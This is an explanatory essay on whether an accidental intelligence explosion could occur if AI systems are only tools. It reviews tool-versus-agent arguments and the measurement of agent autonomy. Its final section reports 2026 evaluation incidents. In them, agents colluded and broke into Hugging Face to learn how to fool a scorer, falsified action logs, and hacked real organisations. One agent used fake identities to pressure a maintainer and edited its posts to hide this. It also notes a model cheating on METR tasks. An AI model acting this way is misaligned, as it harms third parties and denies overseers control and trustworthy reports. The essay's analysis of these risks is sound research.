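# Could an intelligence explosion happen by accident if AI systems are only tools?

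## What is the worry, and what is the argument against it?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) contributes so much to AI research that progress keeps accelerating, and advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. Muehlhauser (2012) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that once machines began to think, they would probably soon surpass human abilities. It became a practical matter in the 2020s, when the companies that build the most capable AI systems started using those systems to do parts of their own research.

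One worry is that an intelligence explosion could start without anyone intending it. Against this, some argue that current AI systems are tools, that tools act only on goals people give them, and that there is therefore no need to worry about an accidental explosion. Judging between the two views requires defining several terms first, most importantly "accidental".

### Good's argument

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the British mathematician and statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far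 behind. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) makes explicit a step that Good left implicit, which is that the process can repeat. A first system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at AI research and at everything else. Good's "unquestionably" is open to question, since later writers have doubted that better designers guarantee an explosion.

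Good's argument is about what a machine could do, not what it wants. An earlier version, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), says that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine", which implies that somebody else puts it to work. Good (1962) did consider the machine's wishes, but as an obstacle. He worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

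### Two definitions and a neighbouring term

Writers now use Good's phrase in two senses. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, mean a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances "into months or less". The 22 authors come from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. They contrast an explosion with the fast but largely steady progress of recent years, and leave a precise, measurable definition to future work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the term more strictly, only for AI capabilities that "go to infinity in finite time".

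The arithmetic behind that second definition is simple, even though the definition sounds like nonsense. Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles in a year, then in six months, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The waiting times (1 + ½ + ¼ + … years) add up to two years, so in theory infinitely many doublings fit within that time. Under ordinary exponential growth, every doubling would take a year. After 21 months of the accelerating process, the next two doublings take a little over two months, compared with two years at the starting pace. By then the process has met the looser definition, even though capability is still finite.

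Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become literally infinite. A model in which it does must stop matching reality before then, for instance because capability reaches a practical limit. He also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without approaching infinity at a particular date, and it would be odd not to call such growth an intelligence explosion. From here on, "intelligence explosion" has a looser meaning, which is years of progress in months or less through AI's own contribution to AI research.

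Recursive self-improvement is a broader idea than an intelligence explosion, though people often conflate the two. Ord uses the phrase for any process in which AI helps to build better AI, which in turn helps to build better AI, whether people still do nearly all of the work or none of it. The gains may explode, speed up progress by some fixed multiple, or fizzle out. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the phrase more narrowly in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) to mean a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. It adds that this has not happened and is not inevitable. Cunningham and colleagues complain that the term has no settled use, and that the loosest definitions fit almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. Computer chips would fit, for example, because engineers design better chips with software that runs on the previous ones.

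In Ord's inclusive sense, then, recursive self-improvement is already under way, and there is little to argue about. Where it leads is still open and depends on whether each round of gains outweighs the growing difficulty of the next.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes feedback loops that run through software, chip technology and chip production. Most of the present concern is with software because, as Chan and colleagues explain, a company can put an improved system to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the extreme case, a "software intelligence explosion", as ever faster progress from software alone, with hardware held constant.

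### How people build an AI model, and what AI research is

A current AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a very large set of numbers that determine what output follows from a given input. Engineers start with random numbers and run a training program that adjusts them automatically using an enormous body of text. The program has the model predict the next fragment of a passage, compares the prediction with the actual text, and changes the numbers slightly to make the right answer more likely. After many repetitions, the model can produce fluent prose and working computer code. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

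Further training then makes this raw model useful. Some of this training uses demonstrations by human experts. For mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, developers increasingly let the model generate its own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. Staff then test the trained model for abilities, faults and dangers, and the company decides whether and how to release it.

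*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers often start using new models for their own work before the public sees them. The report is based on a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. The gap between internal and public use may widen. In Field's (2026) study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

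AI research is the work of making each new model better than the last. Toner and colleagues divide it between the two main jobs at the leading companies. Research scientists think up hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep them from crashing, find bugs, make programs run more efficiently, and collect or generate data. For example, a team might suspect that more worked proofs in the training data would improve a model's reasoning. It would prepare two or three versions of the data, train a small model on each, and compare their scores. If the difference held up, it would use the best version in the next large run. Nearly every step happens on a computer and many produce a number, which is why Chan and colleagues think AI research may be automated earlier than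 most other work.

AI tools already do some of the work of AI development. Toner and colleagues report that language models are used on a massive scale to grade other models' answers and filter training data, jobs that once required human judgement. One company employee at their workshop had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself.

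The worry is that this continues until AI systems can do the whole job. Software is easy to copy, so a company with one expert-level AI researcher would have as many as its chips could run. Chan and colleagues make a rough estimate of that number. OpenAI alone has the computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one human working day. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, which could be off by a factor of ten either way. Leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's. It also ignores differences in talent, and Chan and colleagues concede that even a vast number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. Still, a workforce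 of that size would build better systems, which would enlarge the workforce again.

If progress did accelerate this way, benefits such as medical cures would come sooner. But Chan and colleagues fear that dangerous capabilities would develop faster than society's defences, that people would lose the ability to oversee systems they no longer build themselves, and that a modest lead held by one company or state would become decisive.

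### Four things that "accidental" can mean

An intelligence explosion would be accidental in the most literal sense if a system began to improve itself without anyone having set it the task, assigned it the chips or approved the result. This is the version seen in films. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* mentions Skynet, the machine adversary of the *Terminator* films, and treats the plot as fiction but the underlying mechanism, AI that develops better AI, as a serious risk.

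In a different kind of accident, the system goes against the instructions of its operator (the person or organisation that sets its task and gives it access to tools) or well beyond them. For example, it might alter the training of its successor when its job was to fix a bug. Several participants at the Georgetown workshop raised a version of this worry. They thought unwanted goals might emerge by accident during training, and a system with such goals could use automated research to pursue them if human oversight had weakened.

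An intelligence explosion could also happen by accident if people automate AI research on purpose, expecting useful gains, and misjudge where it leads. OpenAI has publicly announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, but what would follow from success is far less clear. Toner and colleagues found no consensus among experts on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to level off, and they warn that an explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

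Finally, an intelligence explosion may happen without any company wanting it, because each automates its research to keep up with the others. Toner and colleagues expect competitive pressure to push developers to automate as fast as they can, even when the developers consider the effects undesirable. Some of the people under that pressure seem to agree. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They would have had less reason to ask for this if they thought any one company could comfortably slow down alone.

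It matters which of these a speaker means. Someone who finds Skynet absurd has not yet addressed competition between companies, and evidence that companies are racing to automate does not show that any system has a will of its own.

### The objection

The tool objection has respectable support. Toner and colleagues report that some observers see AI in research as a mundane extension of earlier software, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages, or from paper to spreadsheets. Nobody feared that spreadsheets would run away with accountancy. Anthropic, which has every reason to advertise its systems' independence, describes engineering work in which Claude finds the method but people still supply the goal. Stated as an argument, the objection runs:

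1. Current AI systems are tools: they produce effects only when, and only as, people use them.
2. Whatever agency a tool shows comes from its operator.
3. A runaway process needs an agent of its own behind it, or else someone who intends it.
4. So an accidental intelligence explosion is not a reasonable worry.

The argument works for systems that have no agency of their own, because only a person could then supply the intention that premise 3 requires, and an explosion that somebody intends is not an accident. But premise 1 is about current systems, while the worry is about whatever systems are doing AI research when a runaway might begin. The objector therefore also has to assume that later systems will be tools in the same sense.

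The tool objection often comes with a separate doubt about AI systems' ability. Anthropic itself says that without the judgement to choose which problems are worth working on, Claude is a capable assistant that could not drive AI progress alone. A person could accept either objection and reject the other, because a system might lack research judgement yet pursue goals that nobody gave it, or have excellent judgement and be perfectly obedient.

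Premise 1 depends on the sense in which current AI systems are tools, because the word covers both a hammer and a program that works unattended for hours. Premise 2 depends on whether current systems ever act beyond what their operators asked. Premise 3 is the most important, because in the cases of misjudgement and competition many people act intentionally but nobody intends the explosion. Testing it means asking whether a self-reinforcing gain can arise without anyone intending it and, if it can, when it runs away rather than fades. Showing that one of the premises is false would not be enough to make the worry reasonable. That also depends on how much AI is speeding up AI research now, which parts of the work still need people, and whether those people would notice a runaway process in time to stop it.

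## In what sense are current AI systems tools?

The objection starts from the claim that current AI systems are tools, meaning that they produce effects only when, and only as, a person uses them. For a language model on its own, this is close to literally true. The model is a file of numbers that does nothing until a program feeds it an input. The numbers normally stay the same during use, so a conversation leaves no plan in the model to resume later. Nobody can fine, dismiss or sue the model for bad advice. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) count a robot vacuum cleaner as a modest kind of agent, but agree that a language model by itself "cannot act on its own".

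### The case for calling them tools

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson makes the fullest argument about responsibility in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). (By "slaves" she means servants that people own, and she thinks a robot can be one without being a person.) She points out that people design, manufacture, own and operate robots. They also determine the robots' goals, either directly or by deciding how the robots will acquire their intelligence, so an owner is not excused because the machine learned for itself. When a tool does damage, the fault normally lies with the operator, or with a manufacturer that did its job badly. Bryson sees no more reason to expect moral agency from an autonomous gun than from a cash machine or a dishwasher. Princeton CITP's *Robots don't threaten, but may be useful threats* adds that blaming robots protects the people and organisations who are the real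 moral actors.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier looks instead at what the systems are made of. His 2023 New Yorker article, *There Is No A.I.*, describes GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as something like a version of Wikipedia with far more data, mashed together using statistics. Because people wrote the text that went into it, Lanier prefers to see the result as a new form of social collaboration and thinks it most pragmatic to treat AI as "a tool, not a creature".

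Neither of them draws the conclusion that the objection depends on. Bryson's definition of a robot covers any artificial entity in the real world that turns perception into action, and she calls a digital assistant "an agent, an actor", but denies that it should bear responsibility. *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* treats the place of AI in society as a normative question about what people ought to build and how they ought to treat it. Somebody can be fully to blame for a fire that nobody can put out, so deciding who is responsible for an AI system does not settle whether a process involving it could run away.

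Lanier warns more explicitly that people could design and operate their new tools badly enough to cause human extinction. His example is the Boeing 737 MAX, on which an automatic flight-correction feature counteracted the pilots' commands and contributed to two fatal crashes. The feature did this without having any ambitions of its own. Lanier blames the way Boeing built it into its sales, training and documentation. TechCentral.ie remarks about a later interview with Lanier that his reframing changes how people treat the technology but doesn't change anything technically.

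The best-known defenders of the word "tool" use it mainly to keep attention on human responsibility. Whether current systems also behave like tools depends on how companies have built them, which is what has changed most since Lanier wrote.

### How a text model becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text. To make it act, engineers put it inside an ordinary program that works roughly as follows:

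1. The program assembles a text that contains the operator's task, some standing instructions and a description of the available tools, such as running a command, editing a file or searching the web.
2. It sends this text to the model, which replies either with a final answer or with a request to use one of the tools, written in a format that the program can recognise.
3. If the reply is a request, the program carries it out, for example by running the command on a computer.
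4. The program adds the result, including any error message, to the end of the text and sends everything back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a limit on time or money.

The growing text serves as a short-term memory. When it becomes too long, the program can have the model summarize it and continue from the summary, or keep notes in a file for later. The model still does nothing until it is called, but the caller is now another program instead of a person, and that program may make hundreds of calls without anyone looking.

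The tools have become broader too. According to Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*, Anthropic released a test version of "computer use" in October 2024, which gave Claude screenshots of a user's desktop and let it move the cursor and click buttons. Chai and Railton list Claude Code, OpenClaw and Cursor Agent among the coding and computer-using agents of 2026, and note that most modern agents already have components for planning, memory and tool use.

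Suppose an operator at an AI company asks an agent to do a small piece of AI research, which is to speed up a slow training script without making the trained model worse. She gives it a copy of the code and a machine with eight chips, and lets it run until morning.

The agent reads the script and times each part. It finds that the chips spend a third of the time waiting for data, so it rewrites the code to prepare the data in advance. The next run crashes because the machine runs out of memory. The agent reads the error message, prepares less data at once and tries again, and the run succeeds. It then switches some of the arithmetic to a less precise format. This makes the script faster, but a small test model comes out slightly worse, so the agent reverses the change. It tries three more ideas, which barely improve the speed. It stops at four in the morning and writes a report.

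| What the operator supplied | What the agent supplied |
|---|---|
| The goal: a faster script | Sub-goals: find the delay, keep the chips busy, stay within memory |
| Access: the code and one machine | Methods: early data preparation, less precise arithmetic |
| A budget: eight chips until morning | The order of the attempts, and what to do after each failure |
| A condition: the trained model must be no worse | A test for "no worse", and the decision to stop |

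The case is imaginary but ordinary. The operator chose none of the steps because choosing them herself would have taken all night. As Chai and Railton point out, a user may find it difficult or impossible to specify every element of a task in advance. A taxi passenger names a destination and leaves the turns to the driver, and a driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to choose each turn.

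The last row of the table is less clear-cut than the others. "No worse" looks like part of the goal, but the operator never said how she would measure it, so the agent picked a small test model and a threshold. If it had picked a lax threshold, it would have followed her words but missed her purpose. So even when the goal comes entirely from a person, the system carrying it out determines some of what it means.

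Chai and Railton say that, for now, the people who operate AI agents mostly set the goals, while the systems are free to form sub-goals and carry out plans. This is derived agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour whose goal comes from someone else. One could instead reserve the word "agency" for systems that pursue goals of their own. *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, an online post, considers this definition but questions how a tool ordered to reach a goal differs from an agent programmed with the same goal, since the two might take exactly the same steps. From here on, "agent" means a system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses those steps itself, whoever set the goal.

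### What philosophers require of an agent

Philosophers have also defined agents in other ways, and some AI researchers set the bar lower. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that the field has for decades viewed all its systems as agents, some of them very simple. By that usage, the script-fixing system is an agent simply because it is an AI system.

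On the most familiar philosophical account, usually associated with Donald Davidson, a piece of behaviour is an action when the agent's own beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. For example, someone walks to the kitchen because she wants coffee and believes there is some in the pot. The script-fixing agent has something that plays the role of a belief, since what it does next depends on what it has read about the idle chips. The instruction to speed up the script plays the role of a desire. A functionalist, who identifies mental states by the role they play, could accept these as a real belief and a real desire.

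Others will say that a desire must matter to whoever has it, and that nothing matters to the system. Chai and Railton see little reason at present to credit AI agents with phenomenal consciousness, the kind that involves felt pains and pleasures, though they add that nobody understands such consciousness well. Employees also take on other people's goals, so the fact that an operator supplied the goal doesn't show that the agent lacks a desire. The difference is that employees also have needs and opinions of their own and can resign, while the script-fixing agent shows no obvious sign of a comparable life outside its task.

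Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" means treating something as rational, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predicting that it will act on them. If this reliably predicts its behaviour, then for Dennett it really has beliefs and desires, whatever is going on inside it. The stance works well for current agents. After the crash, an observer could ask what someone who wanted the run to succeed would do, and guess that the system would try to use less memory. Nobody could have guessed that by inspecting the billions of numbers inside it. The stance also works, barely, for a thermostat, which "wants" the room at 20 degrees, so success is a matter of degree. It fails whenever an AI system makes a mistake that no competent person would make.

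Bryson reads Dennett as saying that people should extend the rights of agency to anything they can best understand as acting intentionally, and objects that doing so has drawbacks. But people can use Dennett's intentional stance to predict what a system will do without granting it any rights, and prediction is what matters for judging whether AI research could accelerate out of control.

The strictest accounts of agency come from the philosophy of biology, and hold that an agent must maintain itself and that its goals come from that need. A bacterium that swims towards sugar will die if it stops finding any, so things can go well or badly for the bacterium itself. An AI agent's owner pays for its electricity, and the model will be just as intact tomorrow if it fails at its task today. If self-maintenance is essential, current systems are not agents, and the tool view is correct. But this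 matters little to whether an intelligence explosion could happen by accident, because the requirement separates living things from machines, and a machine could fail it while running an entire research department.

Chai and Railton propose judging a system on several dimensions, each of which it can have to a greater or lesser degree. Their seven basic capacities are:

- **Representation** of the environment, the system's own state and the actions open to it
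- **Goal-directedness**, or using internal resources to pursue goals or values
- **Expectation**, or assigning expected values to the available actions
- **Decision-making**, or selecting and starting an action by such a criterion
- **Planning and self-monitoring** over a sequence of actions
- **Learning** from the difference between what the system expected and what happened
- **Autonomy**, or doing all this more or less without outside control

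The scheme allows for agents with different profiles. A motion-sensitive light switch responds to a stimulus but has hardly any of the seven. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. A smart vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room and turns itself on when the floor is dusty. Chai and Railton count the larva and the vacuum cleaner as agents with low profiles, but exclude programs that only label images, because those take no action beyond prediction.

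The script-fixing agent has a much higher profile than a larva, but it has two weaknesses. It may write that one change looks more promising than another without calculating an expected value for either. Its learning is also mostly temporary. It used the memory error to improve its next attempt, but a fresh copy on another night could not use that lesson unless somebody had saved the notes or used the record for further training. Chai and Railton mention recent advances that let agents adapt while working, so this second weakness may shrink.

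The account based on seven capacities is the most useful of these for the objection, because an engineer could add, measure or remove each capacity, and a feedback loop in AI research depends on them. The other accounts concern whether AI systems belong in a category whose boundary is disputed.

### Could AI have stayed a tool?

In 2012, the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was warning that a powerful AI with the wrong objective would be disastrous. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) that such a disaster was avoidable. He thought the Institute was neglecting the difference between an agent and a tool.

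Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It considers possible routes, scores them and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. It has no reason to mislead the driver. In a passage that Gwern Branwen quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Karnofsky described agents and tools as two sets of instructions. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the available data. An agent then takes that action, while a tool explains it to a person, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. As long as programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can choose whether to build an agent or a tool. Karnofsky expected that even an AI with general intelligence could work as a tool, and thought people should picture it that way by default.

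In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute renamed the proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", an oracle being an AI that only answers questions. The word "planning" matters because much of the danger may lie in the plan. One reader of Karnofsky's post pointed out that driving directions are easy to check, but people might follow a long and complicated plan for something important without understanding what it would do.

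In a 2012 comment that has held up well, another reader, a systems administrator, wrote that once a script answers a question reliably, administrators usually give it the power to act with as little human input as possible. The reader called the move from question-answerer to tool to agent "a natural progression just in process automation".

Karnofsky later changed his mind. Karnofsky (2016) recalls in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had suspected the tool-agent distinction explained why few experts worried about advanced AI, but came to believe that the experts had no such argument. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, also gives a technical reason. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. He did not abandon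 the tool approach, but he saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

Branwen goes further in his reply, arguing that even if people can build tool AI, competition will push them towards agents. Part of his argument is that human checks limit speed. If a human check takes up half the time in a process, making everything else instantaneous will only double the overall speed. If the script-fixing agent made 200 tool requests during the night and the operator spent a minute on each, she would spend more than three hours approving them. A rival who trusted the agent to act without approval would avoid that delay.

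He also argues that human checks lose their value as the machine improves. In "advanced chess", people and computers play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the humans, who were no longer always grandmasters, chose among moves the computer suggested. By around 2007, according to Branwen, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

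Branwen's more ambitious claim is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as quicker and cheaper. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and when to look something up. He offers a short proof that agents are never worse than tools. An agent can always choose only to report its findings, in which case it is a tool. Branwen acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when not to act. This assumption matters a good deal when a mistake would be serious.

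### What companies have since built

Events have supported Branwen's economic argument. At the end of 2024, Scientific American found that the available agents mostly did monotonous work such as writing code or filing expense reports, and the chief scientist of the software company Salesforce wanted to confine them to "menial and repetitive tasks". By July 2026, Chai and Railton described digital agents as among the most commercially mature kinds, with companies using them in software engineering, research and office work. They also cite an IBM and Morning Consult survey of 1,000 developers of business AI, in which 99% were exploring or developing agents. Because "exploring" is a broad category and IBM sells agents, the survey is better evidence of interest than of use.

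*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same explanation as Branwen, that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. The page also makes the stronger claim that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven. The sales of coding agents are not evidence for this second claim.

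Branwen's claim about intelligence has held up less well. Current models gained much of their general ability by predicting passages in a fixed body of text, and a system that does only that is about as tool-like as AI gets. Karnofsky was right that something could be broadly capable without pursuing any goal of its own. But these tools proved very easy to convert into agents. Branwen writes that the danger of agency arising inside a tool seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents. It had learned from text written by people, who make plans. Making such a model an agent then required only running it in a loop and giving it some permissions. More recent training, in which models practise tasks and learn from their successes, has expanded what these agents can do.

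Karnofsky's switch between tool and agent still exists, in a way. An operator can have the program ask for permission before it runs each command, or let it run everything. The first setting makes the model something close to his tool, and the second makes the same model an agent. He was wrong to treat the choice as mainly one for programmers. Operators make it too, often when they are tired, and every approval takes them time.

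Agents also haven't replaced tools. Many people still ask a chatbot a question, read the answer and do the work themselves. *Keep The Future Human* argues that governments should rule out uncontrollable general AI and superintelligence, and that tool AI could provide almost everything people want. The proposal is coherent, but it requires political action because the market is not bringing it about on its own.

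### How long can an agent work alone?

METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed with a given reliability. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours is likely to complete half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. The two hours refer to the expert's time, and the model itself might finish or fail in ten minutes.

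In the figures published with METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-4, released in 2023, had a 50% horizon of about three and a half minutes. METR has since estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In May 2026, it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This figure is best read as a lower bound because METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

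The difficulty is a shortage of hard tests. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks in the collection take a person 16 hours or more. Another problem arose in June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the model cheated on some of the tasks. METR estimated its horizon at about 11 hours counting the cheating as failure, 71 hours leaving those runs out, and more than 270 hours counting the cheating as success. METR considered none of these measurements robust.

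Even the reliable figures are a limited guide to how people can use these systems in practice. The tasks come from software work, and a 50% success rate is too low to leave a model working unsupervised. METR also reports a horizon for 80% success, which is necessarily shorter. Nor does the horizon measure initiative. Without an operator, a model with a 16-hour horizon does no more than one with a three-minute horizon. The trend does show that people can now hand over a working day's task with some chance of success, whereas in 2023 they had to break it into pieces a few minutes long and decide how the pieces fitted together.

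### Where the tool description still fits

"Tool or agent?" therefore bundles together at least four questions, and current systems stand differently on each.

Current AI systems are most like tools in where their goals come from. In ordinary use, a person decides that the script should be faster, and the agent's sub-goals follow from that. The person does not determine everything, because the agent has to interpret the request, as it did with "no worse", and training can leave habits that no operator asked for. Chai and Railton recall a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew because a change meant to make it more agreeable had made it sycophantic. Users had not asked for flattery, and OpenAI had not wanted that much of it. Whether systems go further and pursue ends that their operators would reject is an empirical question, and the incidents of 2026 are part of the evidence.

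AI systems also still depend on a person to start them, though the connection has become less direct. A person may schedule an agent once and have it run every night for a year. Chai and Railton describe arrangements in which several specialised agents delegate tasks to one another, so the immediate caller of a model may be another AI system. The person who started the process may not know how many calls followed or what they were for.

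A spreadsheet recalculates and waits for its user, while an AI agent can take hundreds of steps before anyone looks, so the word "tool" no longer describes well how long these systems act on their own. The word hardly fits the way agents choose how to do a task, because customers are paying for them to have that freedom.

Premise 1 therefore fails as a description of AI agents. They may produce effects only after a person has started them, but they no longer produce them only as that person directs. The objector can fall back on premise 2 and say that these systems derive their agency from their operators. This description is much better, and it is accurate for most everyday use. But it is less reassuring than it sounds, because an operator can give a system any goal, and AI companies already want to hand over the goal of making the next model better. The companies would not need a single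 agent with that goal if Eric Drexler is right that a collection of narrow AI services could together automate AI research.

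## Do current systems act beyond what their operators asked?

The objector could still argue that an AI system gets its agency from its operator. In most everyday work the operator does set the goal, but may not determine how the system pursues it. In the summer of 2026, three organisations reported that AI agents under test had pursued their assigned goals in ways nobody had asked for, and in some cases in ways their instructions ruled out.

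All three were measuring how well AI models can hack. Developers and governments do this to find out what safeguards a model needs. In a typical test, the organisers put a piece of secret data, called a flag, on another computer, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. So the operators had asked the agents to carry out an attack, but not on a real target.

Much of the evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning, the text a model produces while working out what to do next. When investigators write that an agent believed or intended something, they are usually relying on this text, which may not reveal everything that determines what a model does.

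### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. Each task specified a software flaw, and the agent was instructed to get the flag by exploiting only that flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained access to parts of its live systems and, according to OpenAI's technical account, downloaded four private code repositories.

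The trouble started with tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. An agent stuck on one of them left a message asking for ideas, and others soon joined in. Within hours, they worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task.

The agents did not think this would be enough. They had concluded from a published paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to get past the scorer and broke into Hugging Face to look for clues to how it worked.

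Early accounts explained the attack as a search for answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were looking for solutions in Hugging Face's datasets and that the AI "was just completing a task". OpenAI's technical account in August still describes agents trying to find the solutions online. METR concluded that many agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution, and that the main motive for the attack seemed to be learning how to fool the scorer. Agents with that motive had given up on the task and were working only for the score, whereas agents looking for solutions in the wrong place would still have been trying to do it.

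The agents also organised themselves. One of them handed out roughly a tenth of all the work assignments on the message board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on to others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances to get information for the rest. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions. About 7% falsified parts of it, apparently only as small trials. In the cases METR saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not human staff.

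OpenAI's own choices contributed a good deal to the attack. It unintentionally set impossible tasks, and it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. On 27 June, staff had traced suspicious activity to an earlier round of the same test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

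Nobody at OpenAI asked the agents to contact each other, break into another company or falsify records. METR found that the agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unethical and outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board still joined in. They had received requests and assignments from other agents and may have taken these for instructions. If so, an agent that joined late got the aim of attacking Hugging Face from another AI system, and only indirectly from its operator.

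### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review found six runs in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. These runs affected three organisations, and the two that Anthropic had managed to reach by the time it published had not noticed the break-ins.

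In these tests, the instructions said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. Claude did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that supplied the test environment. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

Four of the six runs involved the same target. The organisers had invented a company whose name matched a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the invented company, found the real one and attacked it, obtaining login credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but this never led it to stop.

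In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early in its reasoning, the model noted that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet it could see was fake, partly because the year on the computers was 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged.

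In the last case, an unreleased research model could not reach its intended target, so it scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that this target was real and unrelated to the exercise, and it ended the attack without anyone telling it to.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which is somewhat reassuring. But the rate was presumably higher among runs that went wrong, because a model that can reach its intended target is unlikely to look for another.

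### The British government's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar problem in its own work in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models at a hacking challenge. In 10 of these attempts, an agent went beyond the scope of the test on the live internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The agent also posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge,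 and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. These actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five, and in one of Sol's 35. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 combined runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence.

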